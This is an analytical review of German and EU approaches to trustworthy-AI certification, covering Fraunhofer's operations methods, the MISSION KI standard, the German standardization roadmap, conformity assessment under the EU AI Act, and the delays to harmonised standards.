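*Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026), which Poretschkin again co-authored, sets out methods for making AI systems trustworthy throughout their development and use. It builds on MLOps, the common set of practices for developing and running machine-learning systems, and adds documents that a team keeps throughout a project. In a "decision record", for example, the team writes down what it decided about a risk, why, and who took part.

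Once the system is in use, the team keeps measuring its performance and watches for unusual data or behaviour. The team sets thresholds in advance, and when a measurement crosses one, the system alerts someone or starts retraining the model.

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers, which often arrive late or never. Fink and colleagues therefore recommend statistical tests that can work without them. For a numerical input such as age, they suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of people below each age in the old and new data and takes the largest difference. If 30 per cent of people are under 40 in the old data and 45 per cent in the new data, the result is at least 15 percentage points.

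The team still has to decide how large a difference matters. With 10,000 records in each set, a gap of about two points is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A team that relied on significance alone would get many needless alerts.

The paper recommends these tests for concept drift as well as for changes in the data, which overstates what they can detect. In the catalog's example of a new law on insurance premiums, the customers stay the same while the right answer changes. A test that uses only the customers' data will not detect this. Someone has to track changes in the law or check a sample of the model's decisions by hand.

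The paper's company case is BITMARCK, an IT provider that serves more than 80 per cent of Germany's statutory health insurers. BITMARCK divides each AI project into phases, assigns decision records to each phase and uses a checklist to decide whether the project can move on. It tried the method with one team before extending it to others. Lisa Prepens, a data scientist there, said the records were an enormous amount of work at first but became easier in the next phase because much of the thinking carried over.

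Sermad Abbas, the BITMARCK employee who wrote the chapter, warns that teams that fill in the records late may use them to justify what they have already done. A bank that picks its fairness metric after seeing the results does much the same thing. Abbas makes a good case that the method is workable in a large, heavily regulated company, but he gives no figures on whether the resulting systems make fewer mistakes.

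### MISSION KI: fixed grades for low-risk systems

Both the catalog and BITMARCK's process require time and expertise that a small company may not have. The federally funded initiative MISSION KI tried to provide something simpler. Germany's academy of engineering, acatech, ran it from May 2023 to December 2025. acatech's *Mission KI* (2023) announced a consortium that would develop quality standards as the basis for a voluntary German AI seal.

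The result came out in November 2025. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) presents a voluntary standard and an online testing portal for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, especially for start-ups and smaller firms. VDE, a German technology association that also tests and certifies products, developed the standard with Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. In its announcement, VDE promises companies a test report but doesn't mention a seal.

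*MISSION KI*, the standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, explains the procedure. The test criteria draw mainly on the Fraunhofer catalog, the BSI's AIC4 and an earlier VDE specification. The standard's six dimensions are data handling, non-discrimination, transparency, reliability, human oversight and resistance to AI-specific attacks. As in the Fraunhofer catalog, the company first works out how much protection the application needs in each dimension, and reliability always counts. For software that distributes electricity, for example, non-discrimination hardly matters, but operators and regulators must be able to understand the software's decisions.

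Each dimension breaks down into criteria, then indicators, then "observables", the individual points that someone can check. The company grades every observable from A, the best, to D, which means the system doesn't meet the requirement. It then combines the grades for each criterion.

| | AI Assessment Catalog | MISSION KI standard |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Criteria worked out for each application | A minimum grade that follows from the protection need; high need requires an A |
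| Who assesses | Developer or separate assessor | The company itself, with optional outside validation |
| Outcome | A reasoned judgement on the remaining risk | Pass or fail, with no measure of the remaining risk |

The fixed grades make the standard easier to use. A small company doesn't have to write its own criteria, and two companies with the same protection needs must meet the same minimum grades. A customer can also understand a pass more easily than a long argument about acceptable risk.

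The grades leave less room than the catalog for conflicts between aims. The catalog lets a provider argue for a compromise between, say, transparency and security. Under MISSION KI, a system with a high need for both transparency and cybersecurity must get an A in each. A company can still explicitly accept some remaining risk, which may soften the rule in practice.

Products with the same grade can also perform differently, because the grades depend on things such as the analyses a company has carried out and the measures it has taken. Two companies could do equally thorough work, both earn an A for reliability, and still sell products with quite different error rates. The standard sets a uniform rule for passing, which is easier than specifying how well each kind of product must work.

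The rule also gives companies a reason to rate their protection needs low, because a high rating requires an A. An outside validator might object to a rating that is too low, but the company can choose not to use one.

The standard is clearer than the catalog about how long a result lasts. A pass applies only to the version assessed and lapses if the intended purpose changes, outside conditions shift materially or someone modifies the system significantly. This partly settles a question that Poretschkin and his co-authors left open in their 2021 study of management systems. The rule still depends on the company noticing the change, which may be difficult if its product relies on a foundation model that another firm updates.

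There was little sign in early 2026 that the standard was being used. The OECD entry listed no use cases in January, but it depends on users to submit them, and the standard was only two months old. In February, VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offered companies help with assessments, from a first workshop to the final report, but named no customers. VDE's consultants work through the assessment and document the results with the company. That may well improve a product, but it isn't the independent judgement a certificate requires.

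## Writing standards and applying the EU AI Act

MISSION KI's voluntary standard is for AI systems that fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. For high-risk systems, the Act sets the requirements, and the EU relies on European standards to make them specific enough for developers to check. Poretschkin was working on plans for such standards before the Act became law.

### The German roadmap

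DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a plan for the AI standards Germany wants. DIN is the national standards institute, and DKE is its counterpart for electrical engineering and IT. Germany's economics ministry commissioned this second edition, and more than 570 experts worked on it in nine groups. Poretschkin and Daniel Loevenich of the BSI led the group on testing and certification.

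The first of the roadmap's six recommendations is to develop, validate and standardise a "horizontal" conformity assessment and certification programme, meaning one that works for AI in any industry. The roadmap proposes that the federal government pay for the programme, for research into testing and for experts' time on standards committees, and that the BSI and the national standards organisations manage the work. Loevenich's employer would therefore help to run the programme, and Poretschkin's does the kind of research that the government would fund. This is normal when specialists plan their own field, but it makes the roadmap weak evidence that certification is worth its cost.

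The testing chapter explains how one programme could serve very different products. For a camera system that recognises objects in front of a car, the tester would first list what could go wrong with the whole car in traffic, then work out which of those risks depend on the camera system and turn them into minimum requirements for it. After the tests, the tester would reverse these steps to see what the results mean for the car. Unlike the AI Assessment Catalog, which assumes a single AI component, the roadmap allows for several. But it lists a standard for tracing risks in this way among the things Germany still needs.

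The programme is also narrower than the one Poretschkin and his co-authors had in mind in 2019, when they wanted inspectors to judge whether an application was ethically acceptable. The roadmap limits the checks to legal requirements and technical specifications and excludes "normative and ethical aspects". This makes a yes-or-no verdict easier to defend, but it is hard to say whether fairness is a legal or technical matter or an ethical one.

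The working group listed nine needs. For example, it wanted test data for which the right explanation of a model's output is already known, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the explanation a method gives is correct. It also wanted fixed points in a system's life when it must be assessed, and qualification criteria for people who test the cybersecurity and privacy of AI.

Some of this led to concrete projects. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), a status report from April 2024, counts 122 needs across the whole roadmap, 85 of them for standards committees. Several of the projects it lists are DIN SPECs, which a small group can produce faster than a full standard because they don't require the agreement of every interested party. The closest matches by subject are:

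| What the roadmap asked for | Closest project on DIN's list |
|---|---|
| Requirements for explanation methods | DIN SPEC 92001-3, on explainability |
| Criteria for AI testing tools | DIN SPEC 92006, on requirements for such tools |
| A way to trace a system's risks to its AI components | DIN/TS 92004, a risk scheme for the whole life cycle |
| Research on uncertainty in neural networks | DIN SPEC 92005, on measuring uncertainty in machine learning |
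| A certification programme for products, systems and organisations | ISO/IEC 42006, on bodies that certify AI management systems |

The last row covers the roadmap's first recommendation, for which DIN listed only the German joint committee on AI and the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which concerns the certification of organisations. It didn't list the two international standards, one for evaluation criteria and one for evaluation methods, on which the working group had wanted to base the programme. After sixteen months there was more progress on tools and terms than on certifying products.

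### Who assesses a high-risk system

The AI Act doesn't require an outside assessor for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Article 43 sets out the routes:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification or emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
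| Other listed uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment, and life and health insurance pricing | The provider |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys | Whoever must assess the product under that law |

A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has designated. The bank in the earlier credit example doesn't need one and can declare its own model compliant. So can an insurer that prices life policies or a company that sells recruitment software. Credit, insurance and recruitment come up often in Poretschkin's work, but an independent certificate for such a system goes beyond what the Act requires.

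Both routes end with the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU law. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the marking.

Kuch and Kirmes, in *AI Certification*, explain what a notified body would do. Both work for Germany's national accreditation body, and Poretschkin co-edited the volume in which their paper appeared. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system and checks whether the technical documentation covers all of the Act's requirements. This is close to the first of Fraunhofer's three levels of assessment, the review of documents. The Act goes a little further, because a notified body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out its own.

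Kuch and Kirmes argue that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, since the international rules for certifiers are abstract enough to cover complex products. They say there is still no agreement on how to measure bias in a data set, how much bias is acceptable, or when a model counts as robust. Certifiers also lack standardised test methods, and perhaps reference data for checking those methods. Without these, two certifiers can follow the same procedure and produce results that can't be compared.

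Until that changes, Kuch and Kirmes regard the certification of management systems as the "only trust anchor available" for complex models such as deep neural networks. In 2021, Poretschkin and his co-authors called such a certificate "not sufficient". Both statements can be true, because the best evidence available may still be too weak. The certificate doesn't settle the legal question either. In *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, its questions and answers on the Act's standards, the European Commission explains that the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has different aims from the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission has therefore asked for a separate European standard.

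That standard is one of ten that the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes them. The others cover risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. For biometric systems, following the standards also lets the provider avoid assessment by a notified body. If a standard were weak, the provider of such a system would therefore escape both the burden of proof and the outside assessment.

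### What the Act leaves an actuary to decide

Poretschkin's September 2025 article for German actuaries discusses having to apply the law before the standards exist. Actuaries often choose the type of model and set the thresholds, so they have to deal with the gaps in the law. They have turned regulation into statistics before, for data protection and for the EU's insurance rules, but Poretschkin thinks the uncertainty is much greater this time.

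Applying the Act starts with deciding whether a model is AI. Poretschkin's example is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that an insurer might use to predict whether a customer will become unable to work. In an invented version, the model computes a score *s* = −5 + 0.05 × age, adds 1 if the customer does manual work, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A 40-year-old manual worker has a score of −2 and a probability of about 12 per cent, compared with −3 and about 5 per cent for an office worker of the same age.

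The numbers in the score came from fitting the model to data on past customers, so the model can be seen as machine learning and therefore as AI under the Act. It can also be seen as a set of rules that only does simple data processing, because people chose the two variables and fixed the form of the equation in advance. In that case the Act doesn't apply. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI, published in February 2025, aren't legally binding, and Poretschkin says their unfortunate wording failed to bring the clarity people had hoped for.

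If an insurer uses such a model to price a life policy, all the duties for high-risk systems apply under one reading and none apply under the other, though the customer pays the same premium either way. A simple model can still discriminate, although there is a case for treating it more lightly because an outsider can read the whole formula.

The next difficulty is Article 10, which requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. Poretschkin points out that the Act doesn't explain what representative means or when data are representative enough. Suppose 5 per cent of an insurer's applicants are over 60. A test set of 1,000 applicants with the same age mix contains only 50 people over 60. If the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the error rate for those 50 can be measured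 to within about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for everyone else. Including 500 older applicants would narrow the margin to about 3 points, but the test set would no longer match the applicants' age mix, and the insurer could argue that either set is sufficiently representative.

Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't specify a fairness metric. As the earlier credit example showed, the choice of metric can determine whether a model passes. Poretschkin finds similar gaps in the articles on transparency, accuracy and robustness.

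Poretschkin advises starting early and drawing on existing standards and guidelines. Many international standards define terms such as representativeness, and supervisory authorities and other organisations have published guidelines. Insurers know process standards, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security, but have less experience with technical ones, so he recommends that they build this expertise. For questions these documents don't cover, he wants lawyers, computer scientists and statisticians to study specific uses together. Lawyers tend to prefer descriptions in words and statisticians prefer numbers, so he considers a common language essential and recommends working from concrete examples.

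This is sensible advice for a firm that can't wait, but it doesn't give the firm legal certainty. Following an international standard creates no presumption of conformity unless that standard also becomes a harmonised European one. Studies of single uses are also slow and expensive.

### Two attempts to fill the gaps

Poretschkin had tried both remedies the year before in a paper on credit scoring, written with Feldkamp, Kappler, Schmitz and Weiss for *Zeitschrift für Digitalisierung und Recht*, a German journal on digitalisation and law. He describes the paper as a joint analysis by law and computer science of how to interpret Article 10's fairness duties for data and put them into practice in credit scoring. This narrow scope makes the task manageable, because he and his co-authors can ask which differences between applicants the law allows a lender to consider, a question nobody can answer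 for AI in general. However, an insurer or a recruiter needs a separate analysis.

In the other paper, *Analyzing the baseline for harmonized standards*, Schmitz and Poretschkin (2024) sought more widely applicable answers by systematically reviewing the relevant international standards on bias and data quality. They assumed that JTC 21 would probably build on these standards. From each one, they extracted the definitions of its concepts, its guidance on implementing and measuring them, and its advice on handling conflicting requirements.

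They found that the standards mostly measure bias by comparing groups and by looking at accuracy. According to the standards, the right approach depends on the context and on the needs of the people involved. The standards offer more ways to reduce bias than the Act requires, but are inconsistent with one another. A firm that follows Poretschkin's advice to consult the existing standards may therefore find more than one answer.

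The focus on groups and accuracy is not entirely neutral. In the credit example, it would probably favour equal opportunity, which the invented model passed, over statistical parity, which it failed. Group measures can also miss unfairness between individuals, such as when a bank treats two women with identical finances differently.

Context also limits what a standard can settle. If the right metric depends on the use, a horizontal standard can list the options and require a reason for the choice, much as the catalog does, but it can't specify which one a bank should use. According to DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* (2024), JTC 21 started work in September 2024 on adopting the first part of an international series on data quality. That part contains an overview, terminology and examples, so it may help people discuss representative data without specifying how much is enough.

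### Late standards and a later deadline

The harmonised standards were due in August 2025, but that April CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. In October they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

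The law firm CMS reports that the package also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules. He attributes them to a conflict between meeting the legal deadline and producing sound standards that most participants support. Consensus matters more here than in most technical committees because harmonised standards carry legal weight.

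In the spring of 2026, the European Commission still expected the first harmonised standards to be published that year. After publication, the Commission reviews each standard against the Act before the EU's Official Journal can cite it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

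This somewhat weakens Poretschkin's complaint that firms had to act while the documents were missing. When he wrote, insurers had eleven months left. But a standard published at the end of 2026 would again leave them about eleven months, and the Commission's review would take up part of that time. The delay also leaves the people whom the systems judge with less protection. If a biased credit model rejects an applicant in early 2027, discrimination and data protection law still applies, but the bank doesn't yet have to meet the Act's requirements for data and testing.

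### Who should carry the cost, and who should decide

Poretschkin wants requirements that are specific enough to apply. Many firms worry about the work that specific requirements bring, and Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) set out these firms' complaints about the burden of standards. According to the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025), the Act's requirements are deliberately abstract, which makes them hard to implement, and the purpose of standards is to make them more prescriptive.

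The two complaints are compatible, because a firm has to pay someone to work out what the law means if there is no standard, and to read and apply the standards if there are ten. The cost is hardest on small companies because much of it doesn't depend on company size. If the work takes one specialist half a year, that is 2.5 per cent of the annual labour of a company with 20 employees, but 0.01 per cent for an insurer with 5,000. A clear standard could still be cheaper for the small company than interpreting the law itself, since it can't afford its own team of lawyers and statisticians. If the standard were unclear, the company would pay for someone to read it and still be unsure what the law requires.

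Other critics object that standards bodies shouldn't settle questions of rights at all. Standards committees consist of experts who volunteer or whose employers pay for their time, and voters can't remove them. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant who was preparing a report on the process met the Commission in January 2025 to ask which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the backgrounds of JTC 21's experts are. In the German roadmap, DIN and DKE concede part of the point, calling the social side of AI underrepresented in standardisation and asking for balanced participation, including from civil society.

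Better participation would help but wouldn't remove the problem. Kuch and Kirmes want standards experts to agree on objective, scientifically proven measures, including the threshold at which bias becomes acceptable. A scientist can measure the gap between two groups' approval rates but can't establish by measurement that the gap is acceptable, because that depends on what the bank owes each group.

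Poretschkin's article doesn't address this objection directly. He looks to harmonised standards to make the Act more concrete, but he also wants lawyers to help interpret it, and the credit scoring paper is an example of that approach. One could build on it by dividing the work. Standards bodies would specify how to calculate each fairness metric, how much data the calculation needs and how to report the result. Legislators, courts or supervisory authorities would decide which metric applies to lending and how large a gap is legal.

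That would keep the most political choices away from JTC 21, but it would be slow, because someone with legal authority would have to decide for each kind of use. The Commission also reviews standards before they are cited in the Official Journal, but this is a weaker safeguard. The Commission can reject a standard that contradicts the Act, but the Act doesn't name a fairness metric, so the Commission has little to compare the metric in a standard with.
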